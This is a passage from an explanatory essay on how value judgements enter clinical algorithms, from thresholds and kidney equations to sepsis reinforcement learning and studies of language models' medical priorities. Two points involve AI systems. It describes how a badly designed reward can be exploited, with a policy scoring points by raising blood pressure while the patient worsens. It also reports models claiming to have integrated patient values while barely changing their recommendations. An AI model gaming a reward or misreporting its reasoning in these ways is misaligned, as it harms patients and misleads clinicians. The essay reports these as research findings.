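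Some mistakes about thresholds don't involve value judgements. Putting these figures into a version of the original formula gives a threshold of 83%, which nobody uses in practice. Djulbegovic and colleagues explain that this version counts the clots twice, once as the disease and once as the harm the disease does. Their own comparison with clinical guidelines mixes different time periods. They suggest that their thresholds fit guidelines that class a five-year recurrence risk of 3% or less as low and one above 30% as high, but the trial's figures cover a year at most. The comparison therefore can't show whether the guidelines gave bleeding the right weight.

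A single risk threshold for everyone, such as 10% for statins, can also fail for both technical and value-based reasons. Weisenthal points out that if the drug's effect varies with age, the threshold will be wrong for some age groups. Better data about the drug could correct that, but it wouldn't help patients whose preferences don't fit the threshold. Some philosophers propose letting patients set their own.

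Doctors can often order a test before deciding whether to treat. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. If the probability is below the lower threshold, the doctor should withhold treatment, and if it is above the higher one, she should treat without testing. If it is in between, she should do the test and base treatment on the result. Calculating the thresholds requires the test's reliability and risks, which researchers can measure, but it still requires putting the benefits and harms of treatment on a common scale.

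### Which errors are worth accepting?

When a hospital lowers a program's threshold, the program misses fewer ill patients and raises more false alarms. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) wrote that statistical theory offers ways of "objectively determining" such thresholds, depending on whether the physician is concerned with health costs, financial costs or the information a test provides. The threshold is objective in the sense that anyone who shares the physician's concern should arrive at the same one.

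Some standard methods appear to avoid a value judgement. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes how developers show a clinical team the number of alerts at several thresholds, the share of alerts that would be correct, and the share of cases the program would catch (its sensitivity). The team then chooses a threshold. It might accept two or three alerts for each real case, or use Youden's index, a statistical rule that selects the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients the program does not flag).

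Youden's index contains no explicit utilities, but it still weights missed cases against false alarms. If 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, missing one of them lowers sensitivity by one percentage point, and nine false alarms among the 900 healthy patients lower specificity by the same amount. The index therefore counts a missed case as nine times as bad as a false alarm. If only 10 of the 1,000 were ill, it would count a missed case as 99 times as bad. The weight depends only on how common the disease is, not on how serious it is or how unpleasant the treatment is. *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* similarly warns that the value that best separates high-risk from low-risk patients need not be the value at which a doctor should intervene, which depends on how the patient views the risks.

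Decision curve analysis makes these weights visible. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced it in *Decision curve analysis* (2006) as a way to compare prediction models by their clinical consequences. It uses the same ratio as Pauker and Kassirer's formula, but works backwards from the threshold. A doctor who would order a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer, but not below it, is treating a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The method uses this ratio to give each model a score called net benefit:

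Net benefit = (true positives − false positives × H/B) / number of patients

A true positive here is a patient with cancer who has a biopsy, and a false positive is a patient without it who has one. In an example from Vickers and colleagues, 10% of men with a raised result on a blood test for prostate cancer have the high-grade kind that benefits from early treatment. A hypothetical second test has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%. Among 1,000 of these men, it would find 40 of the 100 high-grade cancers and lead to 90 unnecessary biopsies. Giving every man a biopsy would find all 100 but would lead to 900 unnecessary biopsies.

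For a doctor with a 10% threshold, nine unnecessary biopsies cancel out one cancer found. The test then scores 40 − 90/9, or 30 cancers per 1,000 men, while biopsying everyone scores 100 − 900/9, which is zero, the same as biopsying nobody. For a doctor with a 5% threshold, the number is 19 unnecessary biopsies, so the test scores about 35 and biopsying everyone scores about 53. The first doctor should use the test and the second should offer every man a biopsy, even though they agree exactly about how accurate the test is.

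A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, so researchers don't have to settle on one. Vickers and colleagues say a model can be recommended if it does best "across a range of clinically reasonable preferences". That helps when doctors disagree within the range, but someone still has to decide which preferences are reasonable. Their own curve for prostate biopsy stops at 20%, because they think it would be unreasonable to demand a higher risk before accepting one. For skin cancer, where a biopsy is much less risky, they think a threshold below 2% or 3% might be plausible. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* tested thresholds from 5% to 20% and justifies the upper limit as lower than the point where it would be "unreasonable to not intervene". Most doctors might accept these limits, but they would be agreeing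 about values as well as data.

### Race and the kidney equation

The choices developers make in an equation for kidney function can affect large numbers of patients. Doctors can measure how fast the kidneys filter blood by infusing a chemical and tracking how quickly it reaches the urine. Because this is laborious, they usually estimate the rate from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and details such as age and sex. The estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, helps them diagnose kidney disease, choose drug doses and decide who qualifies for a transplant.

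For about two decades, widely used versions also included race. Yu and colleagues explain that developers added the race term to bring the estimates closer to measured kidney function. The term raised a Black patient's result by 21.2% in one common equation and 15.9% in another, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) equations*. Suppose patients can join a transplant list once their eGFR falls to 20. A Black patient whose result would be 18 without the smaller adjustment gets nearly 21 with it and has to wait.

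Part of the case against the race term was factual. AP's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that the adjustment rested on studies with few Black patients and a false theory about creatinine, and that it made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were. But Yu and colleagues note that developers also made a value judgement when they chose matching measured kidney function as closely as possible as their main target. An equation can be accurate overall by that measure and still delay transplants for one group.

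*Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* recounts how a national task force spent ten months comparing 26 approaches after hospitals began to challenge the race term. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* lists the task force's criteria, which included agreement with measured kidney function, the diversity of the population used to develop each equation, the consequences for care and patient-centredness. In 2021 the task force recommended a new equation, fitted without race, to balance accuracy and equity.

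The new equation makes different errors. *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, reports that it tends to underestimate kidney function in Black people and slightly overestimate it in others, for whom the 2009 equation was more accurate. Williams (2023) objects to the change in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, arguing that the original equation led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured kidney function. He also cites a projection that the new equation would remove the diagnosis of kidney disease from 5.51 million non-Black adults. Researchers can count the people each equation misclassifies and track what happens to them, but this evidence alone won't determine how many missed diagnoses in one group would outweigh a delayed transplant in another.

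How much an error matters also depends on what the doctor uses the estimate for. If the equation underestimates a patient's kidney function, she may qualify for a transplant sooner, but her doctor may also give her too little of a drug that the kidneys clear. The National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a group of American pharmacy organisations have called for race-free estimates for medication decisions too, so the balance between these errors now matters beyond transplants.

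Better measurement can reduce the conflict between accuracy and equity. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, an English study of people with moderate kidney disease, found that the 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate for Black participants than for white ones. It found no evidence of this gap with equations that included cystatin C, another substance in the blood. If a second blood test makes the estimates accurate for everyone, there is less need to decide whose errors matter more, though a health service still has to decide whether the test is worth its cost.

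Since January 2023, American transplant centres have also had to credit Black patients with the waiting time they lost because of the old equation. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates gained a median of 1.7 years. The policy was associated with an immediate rise of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and no significant change among others. The study compared trends before and after the policy, so something else may have contributed to the rise. Whether the health system owed these patients the time is a question about fairness, which even a perfect estimate of the policy's effect would not answer.

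### When one treatment is better on every outcome

In each of these examples, the options are close or the stakes are divided between groups, but values also matter when the choice of treatment seems clear. Yu and colleagues describe an eight-year-old boy who is very short, has very little growth hormone and carries a mutation in the gene for it. They consider hormone treatment for him uncontroversial. They contrast him with a fourteen-year-old who is short but within the normal range, with no known medical cause. The older boy might think a chance of two extra centimetres is worth the effort, while his doctor weighs the small likely gain against two years of daily injections and rare side effects.

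The objection is strongest when one treatment dominates another, meaning that it is at least as good on every outcome and better on at least one. Suppose a new version of the operation in the first example carries a 5% risk of immediate death instead of 10%, and is otherwise identical. The new operation is better whether the patient rates life after surgery at 0.6 or 0.9. More generally, if a program scores each treatment by adding up its results, each multiplied by a positive weight, the dominant treatment always scores higher than the one it dominates. People can therefore agree on which of the two is better without measuring the weights or agreeing on them.

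Dominance still depends on which outcomes are on the list. If the new operation is available only at a hospital far from the patient's family, it no longer dominates once the list includes time away from home. Developers can make dominance more common by shortening the list, so a program that finds one treatment better on every outcome may have left out an outcome on which that treatment is worse. Dominance also requires agreement about whether more or less of each outcome is better. Nearly everyone prefers less pain, but a patient near the end of life may not want to live longer.

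Strict dominance is also rarer than it looks, since almost every treatment involves some expense, time or discomfort. Even the eight-year-old has to put up with injections, but his case is easy because the expected benefit is so large that no ordinary dislike of needles would outweigh it. He and his doctors need a recommendation that stays the same across all the weights they might reasonably use, which is a weaker condition than dominance.

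Guidelines could apply this idea with two thresholds, as Quanstrum and Hayward propose. *Support of personalized medicine through risk-stratified treatment recommendations* explains that doctors would recommend treatment above the higher threshold, because its benefits outweigh its harms whatever the patient's preferences, and recommend against it below the lower one. Between the two, the right choice could depend on the patient's preferences, or the evidence might be too uncertain for any recommendation.

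As a rough illustration, the treatment threshold in the clot trial ran from 0.3% to 5.9% under the weights that Djulbegovic and colleagues used. A patient with a 10% risk of another clot over the same period should take the drug under all of those weights, and a patient with a 0.1% risk should not. For a patient with a 3% risk, the choice depends on how bad she considers a bleed compared with a clot. But Djulbegovic and colleagues report that some patients would accept no extra bleeding to prevent a clot, so even a 10% risk would not justify the drug for them. Recommending the drug in a guideline to everyone at 10% risk means either treating that preference as unreasonable or relying on the doctor to ask about it.

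## Do real systems recommend different treatments when the values change?

In the surgery example, modest changes to the weights reversed the optimal treatment, but that example was invented and its options were deliberately close. Researchers have run similar tests on real programs by changing the reward in reinforcement learning systems and by telling language models what a patient cares about. Nearly all of these studies use past records or written cases, so they show what the programs recommend, not how patients would have fared.

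### Rewards for treating sepsis

Sepsis is a standard test case for reinforcement learning in medicine because treatment is a series of decisions, the outcome matters enormously and hospitals hold large sets of intensive-care records (Zhao, 2026, *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*). Reinforcement learning programs for sepsis mostly choose doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels.

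The best-known program is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. Its reward function gave +100 if the patient survived, −100 if the patient died, and nothing for anything in between. Using +1 and −1 would have led to the same policy, but the size of these rewards matters when designers add other rewards, because it then determines how much survival counts relative to the others.

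Rewarding survival alone involves a value judgement, even though nearly everyone wants patients with sepsis to live, because it gives the same score to someone who goes home well after a week and someone who leaves after two months with failed kidneys. Adding a second goal can create a different problem. Zhao points out that a reward for short hospital stays can favour discharging patients too early.

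Rewarding only the final outcome also causes a technical problem. A record may cover eighteen four-hour periods but contain only one outcome, so it is hard for an algorithm to work out which doses helped. Intermediate rewards can help by giving credit for earlier signs of recovery.

Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, describe a theorem about when such hints leave the goal unchanged. Suppose the designers rate the health of every patient state, and the reward at each step is the change in that rating. A patient who goes from 40 to 70 and then back to 55 earns 30 points and loses 15. The total is 15, which is simply the last rating minus the first. If the rating is reset to the same value for everyone when treatment ends, the total depends only on how ill the patient was at the start. No choice of doses can raise it, so the best policy is the same with the hints as without them. In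 symbols, the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is the health rating and γ is the discount applied to later rewards.

Other intermediate rewards do change the goal, sometimes by accident. A designer might award a point whenever a patient's mean blood pressure is between 70 and 80. Xu and colleagues warn that such a rule can encourage treatments that raise blood pressure directly. A program could then earn points for a patient whose underlying illness was getting worse. Its policy would be optimal under that reward, but anyone who wants patients to survive would call the reward badly designed.

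Even a reward based on death requires a decision about which deaths to count. In their comparisons, Xu and colleagues count deaths before discharge from intensive care instead of deaths within 90 days. They argue that a program should be judged only on outcomes it can control. If it were penalised for a death 60 days after discharge, it might wrongly learn that stabilising the patient had been a mistake. This is a sensible technical reason, but the choice also means that a patient who leaves intensive care alive and dies the following week counts as a complete success.

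### Rewarding more than survival

In 2026, two research teams tried to build rewards that capture more of what matters. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) used discharge summaries, in which doctors describe how a hospital stay went. A language model read each summary and graded the patient's course from 1 to 5. The team then trained a reward function on pairs of patients with different grades, so that the better-graded course would receive the higher total reward.

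They trained every policy on the same records with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the reward. Compared with rewards based on outcomes alone, the new reward produced policies associated with more days free of organ support, faster recovery from shock, and about the same mortality. These are estimates from past records, and no patient received treatment chosen by the policies. But they suggest that policies with similar survival can differ in other ways that patients would care about.

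The grades themselves contain value judgements. A 5 means survival with a good recovery, and a 3 means survival with severe complications. A patient who dies gets a 1 if the decline was quick or doctors might have prevented it, and a 2 if it was long and largely irreversible. This order makes sense for judging medical care, because a preventable death is a worse failure than an unavoidable one. But a dying patient might well prefer a quick death to weeks of organ failure. The grades are based on doctors' notes, and three clinicians checked them by reviewing 150 summaries, so they reflect what doctors consider a good course.

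Xu and colleagues used language models to write the reward function. Their formula rewards improvements in a patient's condition and subtracts a penalty for treatment, multiplied by a number called λ. If two treatments would improve the patient equally, the less invasive one scores higher. If the more invasive treatment would help more, λ determines how much extra improvement is needed to justify it, so a higher λ favours less invasive treatment.

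Zhao raises a related objection to putting absolute limits into the reward. Suppose survival scores +100, death scores −100, and a prohibited treatment carries a penalty of 50. Survival is then worth 200 points more than death, so the program will recommend the prohibited treatment whenever it raises the chance of survival by more than 25 percentage points. If doctors want to rule out a treatment, they should remove it from the list of options, because a large enough benefit can outweigh a penalty.

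### Is it a different goal or a mistake?

Two programs can recommend different treatments because their designers have different goals, or because at least one of them has the facts wrong. The recommendations alone don't show which. Suppose doctors gave 100 patients a high dose of a drug and 100 a low dose, with these results:

| | Deaths on the high dose | Deaths on the low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill patients | 40 of 80 (50%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
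| Less ill patients | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All patients | 41 of 100 (41%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

Within each group, fewer patients died on the high dose. Overall, twice as many died on it, because doctors mostly gave it to the sickest patients. Suppose severity is the only thing that affected both the dose and the outcome. A program with no information about severity would recommend the low dose to everyone. That would be a mistake by the standard of anyone who wants patients to live, and changing the reward would not correct it.

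Real programs face this problem because, as Zhao notes, the sickest patients receive different treatment for reasons their records only partly capture. This gap in the records could lead a policy to withhold a useful drug even if its designers cared only about survival. Researchers often check a policy by estimating its results in several ways. Zhao considers agreement between the estimates a useful diagnostic, but the methods share assumptions, so they can agree and still be wrong.

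The clearest way to separate the two explanations is to change one thing at a time. Tan and colleagues held the data and algorithm fixed, so the differences between their policies must come from the reward. Even so, these differences may not reflect different values. The theorem about hints applies to the best possible policy, which an algorithm with limited data may not find. Two rewards that represent exactly the same goal can therefore produce different policies if one is easier to learn from.

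Zhao argues that testing other definitions of the reward should be a main part of any study. If small changes lead to a qualitatively different policy, the researchers have found a problem with how they specified the goal and should not just announce the best-scoring policy. Xu and colleagues warn that small changes in the weights can change policies greatly.

### Finding the best treatment under every weighting

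Researchers can work out the best treatment for each possible weighting of the outcomes instead of choosing one weighting. Daniel Lizotte, Michael Bowling and Susan Murphy published a method for this in 2012 and applied it to a series of treatments for schizophrenia. The drugs differ in how well they relieve symptoms and how much weight patients gain.

Suppose each drug has a score from 0 to 100 on both outcomes, with higher scores being better:

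| Drug | Symptom relief | Avoiding weight gain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 |
| B | 60 | 70 |
| C | 40 | 85 |
| D | 65 | 40 |

Let δ be the share of the weight given to symptoms and 1 − δ the share given to avoiding weight gain. Drug A's total is 80δ + 20(1 − δ), or 20 + 60δ. The totals for B and C are 70 − 10δ and 85 − 45δ. Each total is a straight line when plotted against δ, and the best drug at any δ is the one whose line is highest. C is best for a patient who gives symptoms less than 43% of the weight, B is best between 43% and 71%, and A is best above that.

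Drug D is never the best choice, because at every value of δ some other drug has a higher weighted total, even though no single drug beats it on both outcomes. If a weighted sum is an acceptable way to combine the two outcomes, a doctor could leave D off the list without asking the patient anything.

A series of decisions is harder because the value of the first drug depends on what the doctor can prescribe if it fails, and the best second drug also depends on δ. The method therefore works backwards, finding the best final treatment for every δ and then using the resulting line segments to calculate the value of each earlier treatment. Lizotte and colleagues also extended it to three outcomes by adding quality of life.

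The method helps separate factual disputes from disputes about values. If a new trial showed that B's score for avoiding weight gain was 60 instead of 70, B would be best only between about 56% and 67%. The trial would move the boundaries, but it couldn't show where a particular patient's values fall relative to them.

Xu and colleagues also calculate a set of trade-offs, but then select one. They score candidate reward functions on how well each tracks patients' outcomes, avoids relying on old measurements and favours efficient treatment. They keep the candidates that can't improve on one score without getting worse on another, and choose the one closest to a hypothetical function with the best score on all three. Measuring closeness requires putting the three scores on a common scale, so this last step again requires choosing weights.

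### One boy and three roles

With a language model, a user can change the values without rewriting any code. Yu and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 with the case of a fourteen-year-old boy whose short stature has no known medical cause. His growth hormone level peaked at 8 in a test. American doctors usually count anything above 10 as normal, while many other countries use 7, so even whether he has a deficiency depends on where he lives.

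*The Value Sensitivity Gap* describes a test in which researchers gave the boy's case to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and asked it to take the perspective of his physician, his insurance company and his parents in turn. Its assessments of the risks and benefits differed. The boy's medical details were the same each time, so facts about growth hormone don't explain the difference.

However, asking the model to speak for an insurer is partly asking it to argue the insurer's case, and a human asked to play all three roles would probably give three answers too. The demonstration shows that users can steer the model, but one case can't show how far, or what it would recommend without an assigned role. Yu and colleagues point out that a model has a default recommendation anyway, which depends on its training text and on the people who wrote and ranked example answers. Only about 40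 people did this work for InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model.

### Do models respond to what a patient wants?

A more realistic test keeps the role the same and adds a statement from the patient. Sanjay Basu, an American physician, did this in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, partly to provide data for proposed "Values In the Model" labels. His two cases, drawn from care notes, were a chemotherapy patient with no primary care doctor and a patient with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder.

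Each case came in 13 versions. One contained no preferences, and the others each added a sentence such as "I prefer the safest option even if potential benefit is smaller." These sentences formed opposing pairs on six subjects, including risk, cost, and quality versus length of life. Four models answered every version once. Each time, they gave a recommendation, rated its aggressiveness from 1 to 5, and marked whether they had taken the patient's values into account.

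When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2 rated its recommendations 3.5 on average and DeepSeek-R1 rated its own 3.0, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro both averaged 2.0. When the patient stated a preference, every model marked the patient's values as acknowledged every time, but the ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average, depending on the model.

The paper describes these shifts as 3% to 7% of the maximum, which appears to be a mistake. The largest possible shift on a scale from 1 to 5 is four points, so the shifts are about 13% to 27% of the maximum, which matches the paper's index of 0.130 to 0.274. Dividing by four twice instead of once gives the lower figures.

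Even the corrected percentages understate how responsive the models were, because a model can move the full four points only if it starts at one end of the scale. DeepSeek-R1 started at 3.0 and could move two points at most, so its average shift of 1.1 was more than half of what was possible.

Basu also checked whether the ratings moved in the expected direction for the eight statements that should have made treatment more or less aggressive. DeepSeek-R1's ratings did so for all eight, Claude's and GPT-5.2's for six, and Gemini's for five. In the remaining cases, Claude's and Gemini's ratings did not change. Gemini's rating, for example, stayed at 2 when the patient put quality of life first, but rose two points when the patient wanted to live as long as possible. Gemini may have failed to account for the first patient's preference, or its default rating may already have been cautious enough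 to fit it.

The perfect record on acknowledging values is weak evidence that the models used them, because the instructions required every model to integrate the patient's values, and a model can mark a box as true without doing so. A small shift isn't necessarily a fault, though, since a patient with chest discomfort may need the same tests whatever she thinks about risk. The ratings also came from the models themselves, and no clinician checked whether a one-point change corresponded to a meaningful change in treatment.

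Basu then tried six ways of making GPT-5.2 more responsive, using only the heart case. Asking it to list the patient's values first made its ratings move slightly less. Asking it to score each option against several criteria, or to report its own default leanings, raised the number of expected shifts from four of eight to five. None of the changes was statistically significant. This is a pilot study with two cases and one answer to each version, so its ranking of the models could easily change in a larger study.

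### Which values do language models favour by default?

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) studied defaults on a larger scale using VALUEPRISM, a test they built from 50 medical dilemmas, each with two reasonable but incompatible recommendations. In one, a baby born at 25 weeks is on a ventilator after severe bleeding on both sides of the brain. She might survive with serious disabilities. Her parents want every life-sustaining treatment, but several clinicians worry that the procedures are out of proportion. The choice is to continue intensive care or to remove the breathing tube and keep her comfortable.

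The test classifies the values at stake using principlism, a common framework in medical ethics with four principles:

- Autonomy means respecting the patient's wishes.
- Beneficence means acting in the patient's interests.
- Nonmaleficence means avoiding harm.
- Justice means treating people fairly, including in how resources are shared.

The framework does not rank the principles. For each dilemma, the researchers marked whether each option promoted, violated or was neutral towards each principle, and made sure neither option was better all round. The people and models tested did not see these labels.

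Twenty-five American physicians answered all 50 dilemmas. Twelve language models answered each one ten times, with instructions to advise the patient as an experienced physician and choose one of the two options. The researchers used a setting that lets a model's answers vary between attempts.

The physicians disagreed sharply. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, no more than 70% of them chose the same option. The researchers measured the spread of answers with entropy, which is 0 when every answer is the same and 1 when the answers split evenly. The physicians' median entropy was 0.855, which corresponds to a split of 18 to 7. For 11 of the 12 models the median was zero, so each gave the same answer all ten times in at least half of the dilemmas. The models were also no less consistent on the dilemmas that divided physicians most.

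The physicians' figure measures disagreement between 25 people who each answered once, while a model's figure measures how often the model repeats its own answer, so the figures don't show that models are more decisive than doctors. A physician who faced the same dilemma ten times might also give the same answer each time. The difference matters because patients who see different doctors encounter a range of views, but if a health service gave everyone the same model, they would all get the same view.

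The models' written explanations gave little sign of this consistency, because they usually discussed principles on both sides before choosing. When the researchers retested ten of the models without the instruction to pick an option, about 99% of the answers still recommended one of the two, so the consistency did not come only from that instruction.

In a separate experiment with three models, rewording the morally important phrases changed fewer than 9% of answers, compared with 3% when the text stayed the same. Reversing their meaning, for instance by making a patient prefer the other treatment, changed 23%. The models therefore responded to the content of the values, but even then they usually kept their original recommendation. This may sometimes have been right, since a patient's preference is only one of the considerations in each dilemma.

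### How the weights are calculated

Chandak and colleagues used the physicians' and models' choices to infer how much weight each gives to autonomy, rather than asking them directly. For each principle, the researchers scored an option +1 if it promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it is neutral, then subtracted the second option's score from the first's. Suppose the first option respects a patient's refusal of treatment, with some harm to her health, and the second overrides her refusal for her own good. The difference is +2 for autonomy and −2 for beneficence.

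A statistical model then finds the four weights that best fit all 50 choices:

log-odds of choosing the first option = w<sub>A</sub>Δ<sub>A</sub> + w<sub>B</sub>Δ<sub>B</sub> + w<sub>N</sub>Δ<sub>N</sub> + w<sub>J</sub>Δ<sub>J</sub>

Each Δ is the difference between the options on one principle, and each w is the weight of that principle. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing the first option to the chance of choosing the second. Someone who often chooses the option that favours autonomy, even at the expense of the other principles, gets a high weight for autonomy. A second formula converts the weights into percentages that add up to 100.

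| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

All 12 models gave autonomy less weight than the pooled physicians did. Individual physicians gave it anywhere from 16.7% to 81.3%. Eight models fell within the distance from the pooled physician profile that included 95% of physicians. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro, were further away and gave autonomy between 6.1% and 12.8%.

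Putting the percentages back into the equation implies that the pooled physicians would respect the patient's refusal of treatment about 56% of the time, and GPT-5.2 about 22% of the time. That difference is large, but much smaller than the original percentages, 43.7% and 6.1%, suggest. Both rates are averages over all such conflicts, so they don't predict what the physicians or GPT-5.2 would do in a particular case.

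### How reliable are the weights?

The weights depend on the labels, and physicians often disagreed about those. When eight physicians relabelled the dilemmas without seeing the original labels, pairs of them agreed 59% of the time on average. They mostly disagreed about whether an option affected a principle at all, and rarely about whether the option promoted or violated the principle.

Chandak and colleagues then recalculated the weights with the new labels. The top-ranked principle stayed the same for six of the 12 models, and the full ranking for only two, even though just 38 of the 400 labels had changed. They had replaced a label only when most of the physicians who reviewed it chose a different one. The order of the models by distance from the physicians was more stable. Gemini and Mistral Large remained the closest, and GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro the furthest. The evidence that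 some models are further than others from these physicians is therefore better than the evidence that a given model puts beneficence first.

OpenAI partly funded the research, and its model GPT-5.2 drafted the dilemmas, proposed the labels and was also one of the models tested. Physicians checked the dilemmas, rejecting 60 of the 110 they reviewed and editing 24 of the remaining 50. The results show no obvious favouritism towards GPT-5.2, which came out furthest from the physicians. But a different model might have written different dilemmas, which could have changed the weights.

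The test allows only one answer from two options, whereas doctors can also ask a patient to explain her wishes, consult a colleague or look for a compromise. The researchers also chose the dilemmas because they involve conflicting values, so the results don't show how often models and doctors would disagree in routine care.

These findings apply to particular versions of the models. Chandak and colleagues tested the 12 models in January 2026 and repeated the test in July with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The most frequent recommendation from GPT-5.6 Sol differed from GPT-5.2's in six of the 50 dilemmas. The weight on autonomy rose from 6.1% to 12.0%, and the weight on justice fell from 14.2% to 5.9%. GPT-5.2 was outside the physicians' range, while GPT-5.6 Sol was just inside it. A hospital that chose a model because of the model's values would have to test it again after every update.

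The physicians' answers provide a standard for comparison, but they don't establish which weights are correct. The physicians were unpaid volunteers, recruited mainly through academic medical centres, and the study did not put the dilemmas to patients. A larger survey could better estimate what American doctors value, but it couldn't show whether a doctor who gives autonomy 80% of the weight is respecting her patients or failing to protect them.

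## Can a value judgement about treatment be correct, and whose expertise decides it?

No survey can show how much weight a doctor should give to autonomy, but there may still be a right answer. People who argue about treatment algorithms often overlook this. They reason that a recommendation contains a value judgement, that it is therefore only an opinion, and that the patient's opinion should prevail. This argument runs together three questions:

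1. Does the recommendation contain a value judgement?
2. Can a value judgement be true or false?
3. Who has the authority to make it for this patient?

In *Models for Ethical Medicine in a Revolutionary Age*, the American ethicist Robert Veatch (1972) describes a doctor advising a pregnant woman who has taken thalidomide, a sedative that can cause severe birth defects. The doctor tells her that the odds are against a normal baby and, speaking as a physician, that she shouldn't take the risk. Telling her she shouldn't take it adds a value judgement to the factual claim about the odds.

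That leaves open whether the advice is correct and who should decide. It may be true or false that she shouldn't take the risk, or there may be no truth about it. Even if the advice is true, she may be entitled to reject it, just as a competent adult may refuse a blood transfusion when nearly everyone else thinks the refusal is a terrible mistake. If advice of this kind is never true, somebody still has to decide about the pregnancy, and the absence of a truth is no reason to prefer the woman's decision to her doctor's or a court's.

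### Realism, expressivism and relativism

Moral realists believe that some value judgements are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, "palliative care is best for Alice" could be true even if Alice, Bob and the program's developers all denied it. Realism mainly adds another way for an algorithm to be wrong, rather than supporting the claim that its optimum is a technical result. If there is a fact about what is best for Alice, the developers may have chosen a goal that conflicts with it, and a perfect calculation would then lead to the wrong treatment.

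Expressivists think that value judgements express attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* illustrates non-cognitivism, the broader family of views, with a desire for world peace and the command "Shut up!", neither of which can be true or false. On this view, when Bob calls palliative care best, he expresses his support for it. A program presumably has no attitudes, so its "optimal" either reports a calculation or passes on the attitudes of the people who chose its goal. An expressivist can still criticise Bob's recommendation, because his support may rest on a false prediction or conflict with other things he cares about. Some expressivists also accept calling a value judgement true as a way of endorsing it.

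According to relativists, value judgements can be true, but only relative to a standard, such as a culture's or a person's. Palliative care might be best by the health service's standard and worse than chemotherapy by Alice's. This sounds like the conditional claim that palliative care maximises QALYs, which realists and expressivists also accept. But relativists also claim that once Bob knows which treatment is best by each standard, there is nothing left for him to be right or wrong about. Relativism doesn't imply that he should use Alice's standard, because "doctors should follow the patient's standard" is also a value judgement.

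A different dispute concerns what makes a life go well. *In Favour of Medical Dissensus* (Wilkinson, Truog and Savulescu, 2015) contrasts a subjectivist account, on which people should do what they would want under ideal conditions, with an objectivist one, on which some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Both accounts allow Bob to be mistaken. If Alice would still want chemotherapy after thinking clearly about what it involves, a subjectivist can say it is true that chemotherapy is best for her. There can therefore be a right answer even when it depends on what the patient wants.

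### Benefit, futility and words that do two jobs

Many medical words seem to state a fact and make a value judgement at once. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, Hilary Putnam (2002) argues that some words, such as "cruel", can't be divided into factual and evaluative parts. A parent who says that a child's teacher is very cruel has criticised the teacher, and needn't add that he is a bad one. Yet a historian can report as a fact that a regime's cruelties provoked a rebellion.

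The philosopher R. M. Hare suggested that a word like "cruel" could be split into a description, such as "causes deep suffering", and a negative attitude. Putnam replies that the description picks out the wrong cases. Surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible pain but were not usually cruel. Someone who corrupts a gifted young person to stop them fulfilling their talent may be very cruel without causing any obvious pain. Putnam concludes that people can use "cruel" discerningly only if they can imagine themselves into the point of view from which cruelty is bad.

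"Benefit" works in a similar way. A scan can show that a drug has shrunk a tumour, but most people would hesitate to call that a benefit if the drug doesn't help the patient live longer or feel better. Defining "benefit" as a longer life fails too, since six more months of suffering might not benefit a patient like Hal, who had nothing left that he wanted to live for.

Whether a treatment is "futile" also depends on its goal. *Slow Codes are symptomatic of ethically and legally inappropriate CPR policies* (McLennan, Bak and Knochel, 2025) discusses cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which aims to restart a patient's heart and breathing. In hospitals, CPR restores circulation for at least an hour in about 40% of patients, and about 14% survive to leave hospital. Between a third and a half of these survivors have new moderate or severe impairments, so only about 7% to 9% of all patients go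 home without one. An attempt that is likely to fail by one of these measures may have a fair chance by another. The paper also cites a 2012 evaluation which found that CPR was futile or against the patient's interests for 85% of those who received it in UK hospitals, a figure that required judgement as well as counting.

Some ethicists try to avoid value judgements by letting doctors call CPR futile only if it can't restart the heart or postpone death. McLennan and colleagues object that choosing these goals is itself a value judgement. They are right about the choice of goals, but "CPR will not restart this heart" is still a factual prediction and, in Hempel's terms, only an instrumental judgement.

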